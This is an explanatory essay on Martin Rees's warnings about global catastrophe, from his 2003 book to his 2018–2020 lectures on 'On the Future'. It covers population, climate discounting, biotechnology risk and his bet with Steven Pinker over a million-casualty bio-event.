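# Martin Rees's lectures on his 2018 book "On the Future: Prospects for Humanity"

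## Rees's warnings from 2003 to 2018

In the autumn of 2018 the British cosmologist Martin Rees began a long run of public lectures on his new book, *On the Future: Prospects for Humanity*. The lectures dealt with how, in this century, a growing population strains the Earth's climate and wildlife, and how new technology, above all biotechnology and artificial intelligence, makes it possible for a few people to cause a worldwide disaster. Rees had first made this case in a 2003 book and had since reworked it in talks at TED, Harvard, Bath and Surrey.

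Rees studies black holes, galaxies and the early universe, which he has always admitted is an odd background for judging dangers on Earth. In an article for *Times Higher Education* just before the 2003 book came out, he called it an "incongruous viewpoint" but gave a reason for using it. Most educated people know that evolution took billions of years to produce humans, yet many still picture humans as its end point. A cosmologist knows that the Sun has about 6 billion years left, more than the 4.5 billion that the Earth has existed, so most of the history of life may lie ahead. What people do in one century could decide whether the rest of it happens. He asked readers to imagine aliens watching Earth from a distance. After aeons of slow change, they would see carbon dioxide climb within fifty years, the planet start to emit radio waves, and small metal objects leave for orbit and beyond.

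That argument gives a reason to think a disaster would be worse, but it is not evidence about how likely one is, and Rees did not offer it as such. In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision about the book, he said he was writing "as a generally concerned scientist, not specifically as an astronomer", and that he quoted experts where he could.

Rees's posts still gave his warnings an audience. He became Astronomer Royal, the monarch's official adviser on astronomy, in 1995 and held the title for 30 years, according to the Royal Astronomical Society's *Michele Dougherty becomes first female Astronomer Royal*. Dougherty succeeded him in 2025. He was President of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, from 2005 to 2010. He entered the House of Lords in 2005 and sits there as a crossbencher, a member without a party. He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential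 Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

### Extinction and lesser disasters

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. A global catastrophe is a disaster that sets civilisation back worldwide but from which humanity could recover, such as a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions but left survivors able to rebuild. Researchers differ on how severe a disaster must be to count as a global catastrophe. Cremades (2026), introducing a survey of such dangers in the journal *One Earth*, set the threshold at roughly a quarter of humanity dead, or severe disruption of systems such as food, energy and government.

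Rees uses a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why the distinction matters. Scenario A kills 90 per cent of humanity and scenario B kills everyone. Counting only deaths, B is about a tenth worse. B is far worse if the future counts too, because it rules out every later generation, along with any posthuman future, in which descendants are so altered by genetic or electronic means that they count as a new kind of being. Rees presented both answers at Harvard in November 2014. In his TED talk the same year, *Can we prevent the end of the world?*, he called B "incomparably worse" (Rees 2014). The choice between the answers depends on whether people who do not yet exist have a claim on those who do. Someone who gives them no weight has no reason to consider more than the number of deaths.

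Hardly any of the dangers Rees discusses would kill everyone, as in scenario B. In *The world in 2050 and beyond* (2014), the published text of his Harvard lecture, Rees said that environmental decline, extreme climate change and technology gone wrong could bring catastrophic setbacks but "wouldn't wipe us all out". He took his examples of dangers that might from physics. Before the first atomic test, Hans Bethe and two colleagues had to satisfy themselves that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Decades later, some people feared that particle accelerators at Brookhaven and Geneva might convert the Earth into "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter, or tear space itself.

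Rees helped to supply the reassurance about accelerators, which is that cosmic rays collide throughout the Galaxy at much higher energies and have done no such damage. He still found it hard to say how safe is safe enough. Odds of ten million to one against would put the danger below the yearly chance of a devastating asteroid impact, and some people would accept that. Others might demand a billion to one, or a trillion. Rees said he would feel uncomfortable swearing to a billion, because a probability that small is only as reliable as the theory behind it, and theory is shaky in the conditions that such experiments create for the first time. He weighed this against the possibility that forbidding an experiment could prevent the discovery of a new source of energy.

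### "Our Final Century" and its even odds

Heinemann published the 2003 book in Britain on 1 May. Rees had called it *Our Final Century?*, and he likes to tell audiences that his publisher cut the question mark and that the Americans, who want instant gratification, changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. The book covered nuclear war, engineered viruses, self-replicating nanomachines, asteroids and environmental damage, but his main concern was a change in who could do the harm. In the twentieth century, only the few people in charge of nuclear states could destroy a civilisation. Rees imagined a later stage when millions of people would have such power and a single lapse could finish everyone. He doubted that the world would ever reach that stage, which he compared to a house of cards too tall to build. But well before then, individuals acting alone would be able to cause events as bad as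 the worst terrorist attacks. If these kept happening and nobody could prevent them, society might corrode and slide backwards.

The sentence that made the book famous gives odds "no better than 50-50" that "our present civilisation on earth" will last to the end of the century. *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (Tickell, 2003) quotes these words in order to disagree with them. Readers have understood the sentence in two ways. *Vox interviews Martin Rees* (Illing, 2018) says that Rees gave civilisation an even chance. Others, including some reference works, report an even chance of human extinction. The publisher probably started the second reading. One edition was subtitled "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", and the blurb in QBD Books' online listing, *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, says Rees suggests that "our species has only a 50/50 chance".

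When an interviewer for Vision asked Rees whether he was predicting the end of the world, he said no, but that he saw a 50 per cent chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. When the interviewer returned to the "odds of survival", Rees answered, "I mean odds of survival of civilization", and added that he thought it unlikely that everyone would die.

Even so, the event he was betting on is loosely defined. A civilisation could survive a setback as bad as nuclear war, so the sentence in the book and the explanation of it in the interview differ slightly in meaning. Rees later kept to the milder version. Nearly ten years after the book, he told Gizmodo that the odds were "about the same" and that he feared something that would "significantly set back civilization". At TED he spoke of a 50 per cent chance of "a severe setback". When Hulme (2017), in *X-Risks and Human Destiny*,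 asked what the calculation was based on, Rees replied that "we can't really calculate it" and then repeated the figure as a minimum.

The risk from asteroids can be calculated from the record of past impacts. A body a few kilometres across strikes about once in ten million years, so the chance of one striking during a 70-year life is about seven in a million, which matches Rees's "few chances in a million". No comparable record exists for engineered viruses. *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review in The Independent, describes his 50:50 figure as eye-catching and mostly a guess.

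Tickell objected instead that people have announced the end of the world since biblical times. He had "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense", at least once people recognise a problem. Rees gave his best reply at Harvard, where he argued that dangers humans create are recent, so having survived them for a few decades proves little, and "the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable". This is a good reason not to assume that the risk is tiny, but it is not enough to justify an estimate of 50 per cent.

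### The talk that became the book

The Harvard lecture of 6 November 2014, which the *New Statesman* printed later that month, is the fullest early version of what Rees would say in 2018. It opens with H. G. Wells, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in January 1902 on whether science could forecast the human future. Rees had already drawn on Wells in the first chapter of the 2003 book. At Harvard he said Wells "wasn't an optimist" and quoted him twice, first on progress ("the beginning of a beginning") and then on what might end it: something from space, pestilence, poison from a comet's tail, new animals to prey on people, or a "wrecking madness" in the mind.

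The full lecture does not support that. In *The Discovery of the Future*, Wells lists these disasters at greater length than Rees's quotation suggests and says that nobody could call them impossible on scientific grounds. His next words are "And yet one doesn't believe it", and he sets the whole list aside as a matter of faith in "the greatness of human destiny". Rees stopped quoting before this passage, which makes Wells seem more anxious than he was in the 1902 lecture. Rees also left out a distinction that would have supported his argument. Wells separates the plagues of the past, which killed 10 or 15 or 20 per cent, from one that would kill 100 per cent and "end our race", which is close to the contrast Parfit drew about eight decades later.

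After Wells, Rees quickly dismissed natural hazards, because the yearly risk from asteroids or volcanoes is no higher now than it was for the Neanderthals. He then turned to the Cold War, which he regards as a lucky escape. He put the annual risk of thermonuclear destruction in those years at about 10,000 times the risk from asteroids. Given his asteroid figure, that is one chance in a thousand each year, or about 4 per cent over four decades. He also cited President Kennedy's estimate for the Cuban missile crisis alone, which was between one in three and even odds. That is about ten times the four-decade figure, and Rees did not try to reconcile the two. He objected that nobody had asked for his consent, which he would not have given even for a one-in-six chance of such a war.

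The rest of the lecture covered population, climate, fragile supply networks, biotechnology, AI, space travel and the duties of scientists. Rees ended with the builders of Ely Cathedral, who expected the world to last perhaps another thousand years and still began a building they would not live to see finished.

He gave a lecture with the same title, "The World in 2050 and Beyond", in Bath on 9 February 2017, and the University of Bath's report shows that he repeated much of the earlier material. He again said that humans were "destroying the book of life before we've read it" and that robots could not tie shoelaces or cut toenails, though he now specified old people's toenails. He still argued that regulators could no more enforce research rules worldwide than they could enforce drug laws, now adding tax laws to the comparison, and that "whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere".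 He closed, as at Harvard, by saying that it would be shameful to leave later generations a depleted and hazardous world.

Rees had updated other parts of the lecture by the time he spoke at Bath. At Harvard his main example from biology was the influenza experiments that had led the US government to suspend funding a month earlier. At Bath he added gene editing and Chinese work on human embryos, and he listed Go and poker alongside chess as games that computers had won. He now used the slogan "there is no Planet B" for his old warning against mass emigration from Earth. With a new administration in Washington, he also quoted Barack Obama on heeding scientific advice even when it is inconvenient.

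A deeper change was the prominence Rees gave to machine minds. At Harvard, he discussed them late in the lecture, in a part he marked as speculative. In his opening remarks at Bath, he named a shift "from biological to electronic intelligences" as one of three things this century might bring about, along with ruin of the biosphere and a technological disaster. The passage on space was longer too. In *Curtains For Us All?*, a piece for the website Edge that May, Rees (2017) argued that settlers on Mars would be beyond the reach of any regulator on Earth and would have far more reason to re-engineer themselves. That year he also made a wager with the psychologist Steven Pinker over a biological disaster.

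By the time Rees gave the Adams-Sweeting Lecture at Surrey on 28 February 2018, he had settled on a wording for his central claim. The University of Surrey's *Surviving the century* (2018) states in two sentences that the Earth is 45 million centuries old and that this century is the first in which one species can determine the fate of its biosphere. Rees had said almost exactly this at Harvard, but only after talking for several minutes about Wells and asteroids.

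### The Cambridge centre

Rees founded CSER with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whose donation got it started. Hulme asked him why they founded it only in 2012, when volcanoes and earthquakes have always been around. Rees answered that the main threats now come from human action, and that the world is so interconnected that a disaster in one region no longer stays there.

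Rees had given a third argument at Harvard. He said the stakes are so high that studying these risks is worthwhile even if it reduces the probability of catastrophe only "in the sixth decimal place". If a disaster would kill all 7 billion people then alive, lowering its probability by one in a million would save 7,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that a research centre can change the probability at all, and in the right direction, and nobody can measure a change that small.

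In April 2015 the centre was still a network of people with no premises, and its founders hoped to have a research programme running by the summer, according to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015). Rees wanted it to separate the dangers that could become real from those that are science fiction, to find ways of making society more resilient to the first kind, and to warn when a technology looked likely to run out of control. According to CRASSH's *About CSER*, its researchers work on biological and environmental risks, on AI, and on how to manage extreme technological risk in general. Despite the centre's name, its remit covers global catastrophes as well as extinction, and most of what Rees himself fears would fall short of extinction.

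### "On the Future"

Princeton University Press published *On the Future* on 16 October 2018. In this short book for general readers, Rees covers climate change, nuclear war, biotechnology, cybertechnology, robotics and AI, space exploration, and the far future of intelligence. He gives no new odds. That autumn, the interviewer for Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future* asked whether he had grown more hopeful since 2003. Rees replied that extinction was "most unlikely" and that humanity would be lucky to avoid major setbacks. Anjana Ahuja began her *New Statesman* review of the book with Wells's list of calamities, shortened much as Rees had shortened it at Harvard, and named Rees as Wells's heir.

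## The book talks of 2018 to 2020 and their main argument

Rees spoke about *On the Future* in lecture halls, at festivals and on podcasts in Britain and North America, reusing much of the same material. The fullest record is Rees's *On the Future* (2019), the text of an address he gave in the House of Lords. Carnegie Council's *On the Future* (2018) is the complete transcript of a podcast from the council, an ethics institute in New York. Powell's *Crunch Time for the Human Race* is an interview Rees gave to Harvard's newspaper when he came to the university's Center for the Environment to discuss the book.

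Other talks left fewer written records. The Long Now Foundation in San Francisco, which promotes long-term thinking, keeps a video of Rees's *Prospects for Humanity* (2019). The Perimeter Institute, a Canadian physics centre, has an archive entry with an abstract, *Sir Martin Rees, UK Astronomer Royal* (2019). The Washington and Bristol lectures are known from their advertisements, Smithsonian Associates' *The Astronomer Royal Looks to the Future* (2018) and SRA Architects' *On the future* (2018). Cambridge Live (2019) advertised a talk at the Cambridge Literary Festival, and the blog of a local boating company, Let's Go Punting, confirms that Rees gave it.

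| Date | Talk | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2018 | Carnegie Council podcast | Full transcript |
| Autumn 2018 | Harvard University Center for the Environment | Interview from the visit |
| 25 October 2018 | Smithsonian, Washington | Listing only |
| 23 November 2018 | Wills Memorial Building, Bristol | Listing only |
| 14 January 2019 | Long Now, San Francisco | Video and short summary |
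| 27 February 2019 | House of Lords, London | Full text |
| 7 April 2019 | Cambridge Literary Festival | Listing and an attendee's blog post |
| 2 October 2019 | Perimeter Institute, Ontario | Archive entry with abstract |

The Royal Institution talk, "Towards a Posthuman Future", is harder to date. CSER posted it on 6 August 2020 under the mistyped heading *Towards a Postman Future* (2020). The post gives no filming date, so there is no good reason to count the talk among those of 2018. There is also no dated record of a public lecture on the book in Cambridge in 2018. Talk Nerdy's *Astronomer Royal w/ Lord Martin Rees* (2018) was recorded in Cambridge, but it is a podcast conversation in Rees's office.

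### A more crowded world

Rees opened the Lords address with a joke about whether the Astronomer Royal does the Queen's horoscopes. He told it again a month later, according to the Oxford Literary Festival's *Sobering, Very S.O.B.E.R.I.N.G* (2019). In the Lords, he followed the joke with a warning that scientists are "rotten forecasters". His example was Lord Birkenhead, a former Lord Chancellor who published a book in 1930 about the world of 2030. Birkenhead imagined flying cars and babies incubated in flasks, yet assumed that women would still be inspiring able men to achievements that women could not reach themselves.

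Rees then claimed that this is the first century in which one species holds the planet's future in its hands. The economist Robin Hanson disputes this in *On the Future by Rees*, a critical review on his blog, arguing that humans have been changing the climate and the biosphere for a very long time. That is true, but people who cleared forests or hunted mammoths could not have wrecked the whole planet within a lifetime. Rees's own account of the Cold War is a stronger objection, because if the superpowers came close to destroying civilisation in 1962, the first such century was the twentieth. The claim is more plausible if "this century" means roughly the last hundred years.

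Despite his doubts about forecasting, Rees thought one could predict "even with a cloudy crystal ball" that the world would be more crowded and warmer by 2050. World population had grown from about 3.5 billion to 7.7 billion in fifty years, and he expected it to reach about 9 billion by mid-century. The number of births per year had already peaked, but the population would keep rising because so many people in developing countries were young, had yet to have children and would live longer than earlier generations.

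Rees was less definite about population after 2050. He said that if African families stay large, the continent's population could double between 2050 and 2100 to 4 billion, bringing the world total to 11 billion. On those figures, Africa would account for all the growth in the second half of the century. In the book he had been more cautious even about the near term, listing "population sizes" among the things nobody can confidently forecast a few decades ahead. Hanson objected that death rates are steady and birth rates follow fairly predictable trends. Rees's Lords address is closer to Hanson's view than to the one in his book.

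Rees said that better farming, genetically modified crops and perhaps artificial meat or insects could feed 9 billion people. He did not predict mass starvation, and he acknowledged that the Club of Rome's forecasts of doom, which had made the subject unfashionable, had been inaccurate. He also acknowledged that famines now come from war and bad distribution rather than an overall shortage of food.

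Rees was worried about politics. The "Asian Tiger" economies grew rich by offering cheap skilled labour, and he thought that robots and the return of manufacturing to wealthy countries would prevent countries that are still poor from doing the same. Their people can now see online what they are missing, and can travel more easily. He expected disaffection, instability and many more migrants in boats, and urged Europe to promote prosperity in Africa, partly for Europe's own sake.

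Hanson answered that there is little evidence that awareness of inequality causes violent conflict, and that the poor already knew they were poor. Rees had little reply to this. In the Lords he cited the boat people crossing the Mediterranean, who are evidence of migration but not of conflict. His separate argument about lost factory jobs does not depend on anyone becoming embittered.

Crowding also harms wildlife. Rees said that chickens and turkeys already outweigh all the world's wild birds, and that humans and their domestic animals outweigh wild mammals twenty to one. Some of the loss hurts people directly, as when fish stocks dwindle or insects that pollinate crops disappear. He added that many environmentalists value the richness of the biosphere for its own sake.

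### What a harm in 2100 counts for today

How much the world will warm is uncertain because it depends on how much fossil fuel people burn and how much water vapour and clouds amplify the effect of carbon dioxide. Rees thought most people could still agree that changing weather would put more pressure on food and water within twenty years. He thought they could also agree that, if emissions continued as usual, nobody could rule out catastrophic warming later in the century, including tipping points that set off long-term trends such as the melting of Greenland's ice.

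People who accept both points still disagree about how much to spend now. Rees traced much of this disagreement to the discount rate, the yearly percentage used to mark down future costs and benefits. A harm *t* years from now is divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the rate. Seen from 2018, a harm of $1 million in 2100 counts as about $18,000 at a rate of 5 per cent and about $440,000 at 1 per cent. A government using the lower rate would therefore be willing to pay about 24 times as much to prevent the same damage.

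Rees told Powell that 5 per cent is the kind of discount rate one would use to decide whether to put up an office building, and that anyone who applies it to the climate will "write off what happens after, say 2050". This is an overstatement, since at 5 per cent a harm of $1 million in 2050 still counts as about $210,000. A harm's value falls to a tenth around 2065 and to a hundredth only around 2112. Rees's point about a baby born today who lives into the next century is stronger, because by then the discount has removed about 98 per cent of the harm's value.

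He was criticising the Danish campaigner Bjørn Lomborg, whose Copenhagen Consensus, a panel of economists, ranks helping the world's poor in the short term above dealing with climate change. Rees thought environmentalists were somewhat unfair to treat Lomborg as a bogeyman, because Lomborg does not contest the science. Economic growth is another reason for these priorities, besides impatience. If incomes grew by 2 per cent a year, people in 2100 would be about five times as rich as people in 2018. A dollar spent on them would then transfer money from the poor to the rich, while the same dollar could treat a sick child now. This argument is weaker if severe warming prevents the growth, or if the people it harms are among the few who stay poor.

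Against Lomborg, Rees cited the economists Nicholas Stern and Martin Weitzman, who argue that we should pay an insurance premium now to protect later generations from the worst case. Rees combined this with the case for a low discount rate, but the two arguments are separate. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $100 million in 2100 has the same average cost as a certain loss of $1 million, so discounted at 5 per cent it too counts as $18,000 today. Insurance matters because people will pay more than the average loss to avoid one they could not recover from, as householders do when they insure against fire. The argument is therefore strongest where the damage would be very large and irreversible.

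In the book, Rees wrote that it is not ethical to discount benefits to future generations as a property developer would. Hanson called this incoherent. He wrote that office buildings also benefit people in the future, so anyone who wants to value the future more should do so in every choice. Rees could have replied that a developer discounts at 5 per cent because money can be invested at that rate. An investment of $18,000 in 2018 would grow to about $1 million by 2100, so a developer who spends more than $18,000 in 2018 to avoid a $1 million loss in 2100 is wasting money. The same reasoning applies to the climate only if somebody sets the money aside and if money can make up for the damage, but money could not replace an ice sheet.

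Hanson is right, however, that governments are inconsistent. Rees noted that they require stores of radioactive waste to prevent leaks for 10,000 years, which implies a discount rate of almost zero, but fail to plan the rest of energy policy even 30 years ahead.

Rees said that whether people should count for less because they are born later is an ethical issue. He doubted that politicians would win votes with a high carbon tax whose benefits go mainly to people in distant places and later decades. He preferred a large increase in research on clean energy, storage and grids, which he called a "win-win" policy. He told Powell that spending on this research should come closer to spending on defence or medical research. Faster research would bring prices down sooner, so that India, for example, could afford to generate more electricity without building coal-fired power stations. The research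 costs money now, but voters do not have to give anything up in their daily lives, and cheaper power is useful even to someone who discounts the future at 5 per cent.

### Two kinds of threat, and fragile networks

Population and climate belong to the first of Rees's two classes of threat, the damage that people do collectively. The second comes from technologies, above all biotechnology and cybertechnology, that let a few people cause a global catastrophe "by error or by design", as he told the Carnegie Council. The two classes need different remedies, because an agreement on emissions can do a great deal of good even if some countries stay out, while a ban on making a dangerous virus may fail because of one laboratory.

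Either kind of disaster could spread through the networks modern life depends on: electricity grids, air traffic control, international finance and just-in-time delivery. Rees had already published this passage, nearly word for word, in a 2015 magazine piece, *A Christmas message from Martin Rees*. Cities would be paralysed without power, and if supply chains broke, supermarket shelves would be empty within days. Aircraft can carry an infection around the world just as quickly, and social media can spread panic even faster.

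His model for such a breakdown was the financial crisis of 2008. It shows how quickly failure can pass from one institution to the next, but it is less useful as a preview of collapse, because the lights stayed on and the shops stayed open. Rees gave no estimate of how likely a worse failure would be. He complained that people fret about air crashes, traces of carcinogens in food and low doses of radiation while denying newer threats that could be "globally devastating", and he repeated his maxim that the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable. Air crashes happen often enough for anyone to work out the risk of flying, but nobody has a comparable record of several networks failing at once.

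Rees told the Lords that English villages in the fourteenth century kept functioning even when the Black Death halved their populations. A modern society, he said, would face serious unrest once its hospitals were overwhelmed, before the fatality rate reached even 1 per cent. In the book he had put the danger point earlier, when the number *infected* was still a fraction of 1 per cent. Hanson replied that social order generally survives big temporary crises and "would stay fine with one percent infected". Covid-19 tested both views about a year after the Lords address.

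### International bodies and the duties of scientists

No country can solve these problems alone, so Rees asked whether nations should give up more sovereignty to new organisations like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization. He was tentative, telling the Carnegie Council that health, energy and water "may" need such authorities. He also said there that any climate rules would have to be enforced globally. He wanted governments to plan infrastructure and environmental policy at least fifty years ahead.

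Ahuja, in the *New Statesman*, found the idea "surprisingly naive" at a time when populist movements were turning against global institutions. Rees could answer that a remedy may be necessary even when it is unpopular. But his own argument also makes the IAEA a poor model for controlling biotechnology, which worried him most. Inspectors can watch for atomic bombs because, as he said in the Lords, nobody can build one without large special-purpose facilities. Biotechnology needs only small equipment that also has ordinary uses, and Rees doubted that anyone could enforce rules on it worldwide. The IAEA model would suit climate policy better, since power stations are hard to hide.

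With governments so constrained, Rees argued that scientists should promote the benefits of their discoveries, limit the harms and warn those in authority about new risks. He thought they often have more influence through campaigning groups, blogs and journalism than by advising ministers directly. For example, scientists in the Pontifical Academy contributed to the Pope's encyclical *Laudato Si*, which was influential in the run-up to the 2015 Paris climate conference. He also doubted that the British minister Michael Gove would have taken up plastic waste without the BBC's *Blue Planet II*, which showed albatrosses returning to their nests and regurgitating plastic debris.

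The albatross example strongly supports the case for television, but perhaps gives less support to Rees's wider hopes, because plastic in a bird's throat is visible and easy to object to, while a fragile power grid looks much like a sound one until it fails.

Rees did not want scientists to make policy decisions. On economics, ethics and politics, he said, they are ordinary citizens with no special expertise. The historian of science Matthew Stanley gives this part of the book the most attention in *The perils of not thinking ahead* (2019), a mostly favourable review for *Physics Today*. By Stanley's account, Rees wants policy to come out of public debate among people who have enough "feel" for science not to be "bamboozled". Stanley says Rees's models for the scientist in public life are Hans Bethe, Rachel Carson and Carl Sagan. Rees also told the Lords that universities should use their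 experts and their power to bring people together to work out which frightening scenarios are science fiction and how to avoid the rest.

### Moral progress and the dispute with Pinker

Rees described himself to the Carnegie Council as "a technical optimist but a political pessimist". He believed technology could help the world cope with climate change and feed 9 billion people, and he opposed applying the precautionary principle so strictly that it blocked useful advances. He still expected "a bumpy ride", because the gap between how the world is and how it could be was widening.

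This was the basis of his quarrel with Steven Pinker, with whom he also had a wager. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) and *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker used long-run statistics to argue that people now live longer, healthier, safer and richer lives than their ancestors did. Rees accepted this. Pinker also argues that people treat one another better than they used to. Societies abolished legal slavery and judicial torture, and homicide rates fell over the centuries. He attributes these changes partly to people coming to care about the suffering of a wider circle of others.

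Rees denied that the gains in welfare were ethical progress. Life in the Middle Ages was miserable, but there was little anyone could do about it. Today, he said, redistributing the wealth of the thousand richest people could greatly improve the lives of the poorest billion, and the failure to do so is "an ethical indictment of the present century".

Pinker judges an age by what people do, while Rees judges it by the gap between what they do and what they could do. Rees's standard is reasonable, since most people would blame a rich man more than a poor one for letting a neighbour starve. But a widening gap does not show that people are failing to improve. Suppose a society can save 10 people and saves 5, and a later society can save 100 and saves 60. The number left to die has risen from 5 to 40, but the share saved has also risen, from 50% to 60%. Rees would need to show that this share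 had fallen, and he did not try to. He also did not explain the end of slavery, which was a change in conduct and not merely in wealth.

Hanson thought it "crazy" to deny that an era is good just because redistribution could make it better. He also pointed out that large transfers have side effects that may make them unworkable. This is a fair objection to Rees's confidence about the thousand richest people, but it does not show that smaller transfers would fail or that the rich have no duty to make them.

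### What reviewers objected to

The most common complaint was that the book is too short for its subject. Stanley made this point mildly, saying that Rees leaves out much of the scientific detail, so readers who already know something about climate change will get more from the book. Stanley thought its great contribution was to make scientists consider justice between generations, a subject they are seldom trained in.

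Hanson was much harsher. He wrote that Rees "whizzes past dozens of topics" and stays with each one only long enough to give an opinion. He also quoted Rees's own warning about eminent old scientists who over-reach in other fields while admirers shield them from criticism. Much of Hanson's review is similarly cursory, dismissing many of Rees's claims in two or three sentences with little evidence.

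Ahuja objected to the tone, arguing that Rees could list routes to oblivion with "detachment, even jauntiness" because he had no special affection for humanity and saw it as a stage on the way to something else. Ahuja cited Rees's wish for a smaller population and his calm about machines that might replace us, and judged him unsentimental about people not yet born. The climate passages do not fit that last charge. Hoping that fewer people will be born is compatible with insisting, as Rees did in the Lords, that those who are born should not count for less because they came later.

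## The biotechnology warning, the wager with Steven Pinker and Covid-19

Rees warns about biotechnology by contrasting it with atomic bombs, which nobody can build without large special facilities. He told the Carnegie Council that one person or a small group could do something dangerous with biotechnology in a standard laboratory. In the House of Lords, he added that people now take up "biohacking" as a hobby, and that the village idiots of the global village will have "global range".

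His usual example was a pair of influenza experiments. He told the Lords that scientists in Wisconsin and the Netherlands had found it surprisingly easy to make the virus more virulent and more transmissible. He was right only about transmission, since both groups reported virus that spread through the air between ferrets, but none of the ferrets that caught it this way died. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, said it would help people prepare vaccines before the same mutations arose in nature. Critics answered that the virus might escape or that terrorists might release it.

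The US government stopped funding these experiments in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a stricter policy was ready, and to end it in China and other countries with weak oversight. Withholding federal money does not stop privately funded laboratories, or foreign ones that don't seek American grants. In the same order, Trump asked officials to propose a separate strategy for privately funded laboratories.

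Rees doubted that any rules could close such gaps. In *Wagering on catastrophe*, a *New Statesman* article he wrote with Pinker, Rees (2021) recalled the Asilomar conference of 1975, where leading molecular biologists agreed on experiments that nobody should do. Biologists now work in more countries and under more commercial pressure, so he thought a similar agreement would be harder to uphold. He therefore compared such rules to drug and tax laws, and concluded that someone, somewhere will do whatever can be done.

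The comparison with drugs is too pessimistic in one way, because millions of people want to buy drugs and hardly anyone wants a pandemic. But it also understates the danger, because a rule that prevented 99 per cent of dangerous releases, a rate that would be a triumph for a drug law, might still let through one that killed millions.

### Two unknown numbers

Rees's conclusion depends on probability, though he did not put it in numbers. An example that is not his shows the reasoning. If 10,000 people or groups each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster, independently of one another, there would be 300,000 separate chances over 30 years. The probability of at least one disaster would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^300,000, or about 26 per cent, even though each actor would almost certainly never cause one.

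Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Independent actors | Yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one disaster in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 3% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 26% |
| 100,000 | 1 in a million | 95% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.3% |

Nobody knows the number of actors or the yearly chance for each, and we can't safely change one estimate while holding the other fixed. For example, if cheap equipment attracts thousands of amateurs who lack the skill to make anything dangerous, the number of actors rises but the average chance falls.

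The same arithmetic suggests that Rees was too gloomy about regulation. A rule that kept half of the 10,000 actors away from dangerous work would cut the 30-year risk from 26 per cent to about 14 per cent, so it would be worth having even if the other half ignored it.

### The $400 bet

Rees posted his forecast on Long Bets, a website where people stake money for charity on predictions. He wrote that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". Bioterror is the deliberate release of a dangerous pathogen, and bioerror is an accidental one. The casualties had to occur within a six-month period beginning before the end of 2020. Under the detailed terms, they would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead, but not those who died indirectly. The count would come from the World Health Organization (WHO), the US Centers for Disease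 Control and Prevention (CDC) or a third health body, whichever gave the highest figure. Pinker took the bet in 2017, with a stake of $400.

Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a catastrophic biological disaster. He worried about organised terrorists and also about "individual weirdos" with the mindset of people who write computer viruses. The estimate of millions now looks far too high. In their 2021 article, Rees and Pinker put the number of laboratories studying and modifying dangerous pathogens at "many hundreds", which could mean thousands of capable people.

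Pinker gave several reasons for betting against Rees. People overrate any disaster they can easily imagine, and they treat pessimists as serious and optimists as naive. Pinker thought this explained a long run of failed predictions, including nuclear war between the superpowers, the population bomb and the Y2K computer bug. Rees would not have accepted the nuclear example as evidence against pessimism, since he thought the world had been lucky to get through the Cold War.

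Pinker next argued from base rates, or how often something has happened before. If an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, he wrote, the odds are against it. He counted only two successful bioterror attacks. The Rajneeshee cult in Oregon made 751 people ill and killed none, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. An accidental leak from a Soviet anthrax weapons plant had killed 66. All three fell short of a million casualties by a factor of more than a thousand.

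He also thought that very few people want senseless destruction, since otherwise every city would have daily bombings. Fewer still have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous virus, and complicated plots tend to go wrong. This is a good argument that the yearly chance of bioterror is low, but it does not apply to bioerror, because even a careful, well-meaning scientist can have an accident. In 2007 a leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey caused a serious outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock.

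Rees answered with an analogy from finance, where one sudden loss can wipe out years of gradual gains. He thought that rare, extreme events account for most of the risk from pandemics, so a long quiet period is weak evidence of safety. Pinker agreed that such catastrophes are "not astronomically unlikely". Neither man thought that disaster was certain or that the chance of it was negligible, so they disagreed less on this than their quarrel over moral progress might suggest.

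The bet was also a poor measure of a danger that Rees expected to last all century. The 10,000 actors in the illustration would together have about a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. At that rate, Pinker would have a 96 per cent chance of winning a four-year bet, but the chance of at least one disaster over 80 years would be about 55 per cent.

### Covid-19 and the problem of who won

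Covid-19 caused far more than a million casualties, and it began before the deadline. But Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from.

In the first week of January 2021, Rees and Pinker discussed by email how to settle the bet. Most experts then believed that the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men still agreed to wait, because neither could rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. They explained this decision in their joint article that June. By then, they wrote, the lab-leak theory had gained ground, partly through an article by the journalist Nicholas Wade, though most experts still thought an animal origin more likely. They suspected they might never be able to settle the bet.

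They did agree that the world had been unprepared for Covid-19, however it started, and that laboratories working on lethal pathogens needed better security and independent monitoring. They also feared that proof of a leak would turn people against science and lead to regulation so broad that it slowed medical progress.

In 2022 they agreed to settle the bet using the criterion and deadline of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, according to *Betting men*, Pinker's (2024) letter to *The Spectator*. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of 11 had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) shows a final community forecast of 1 per cent and a resolution of "No" on 2 January 2025, so Pinker won under the agreed rule.

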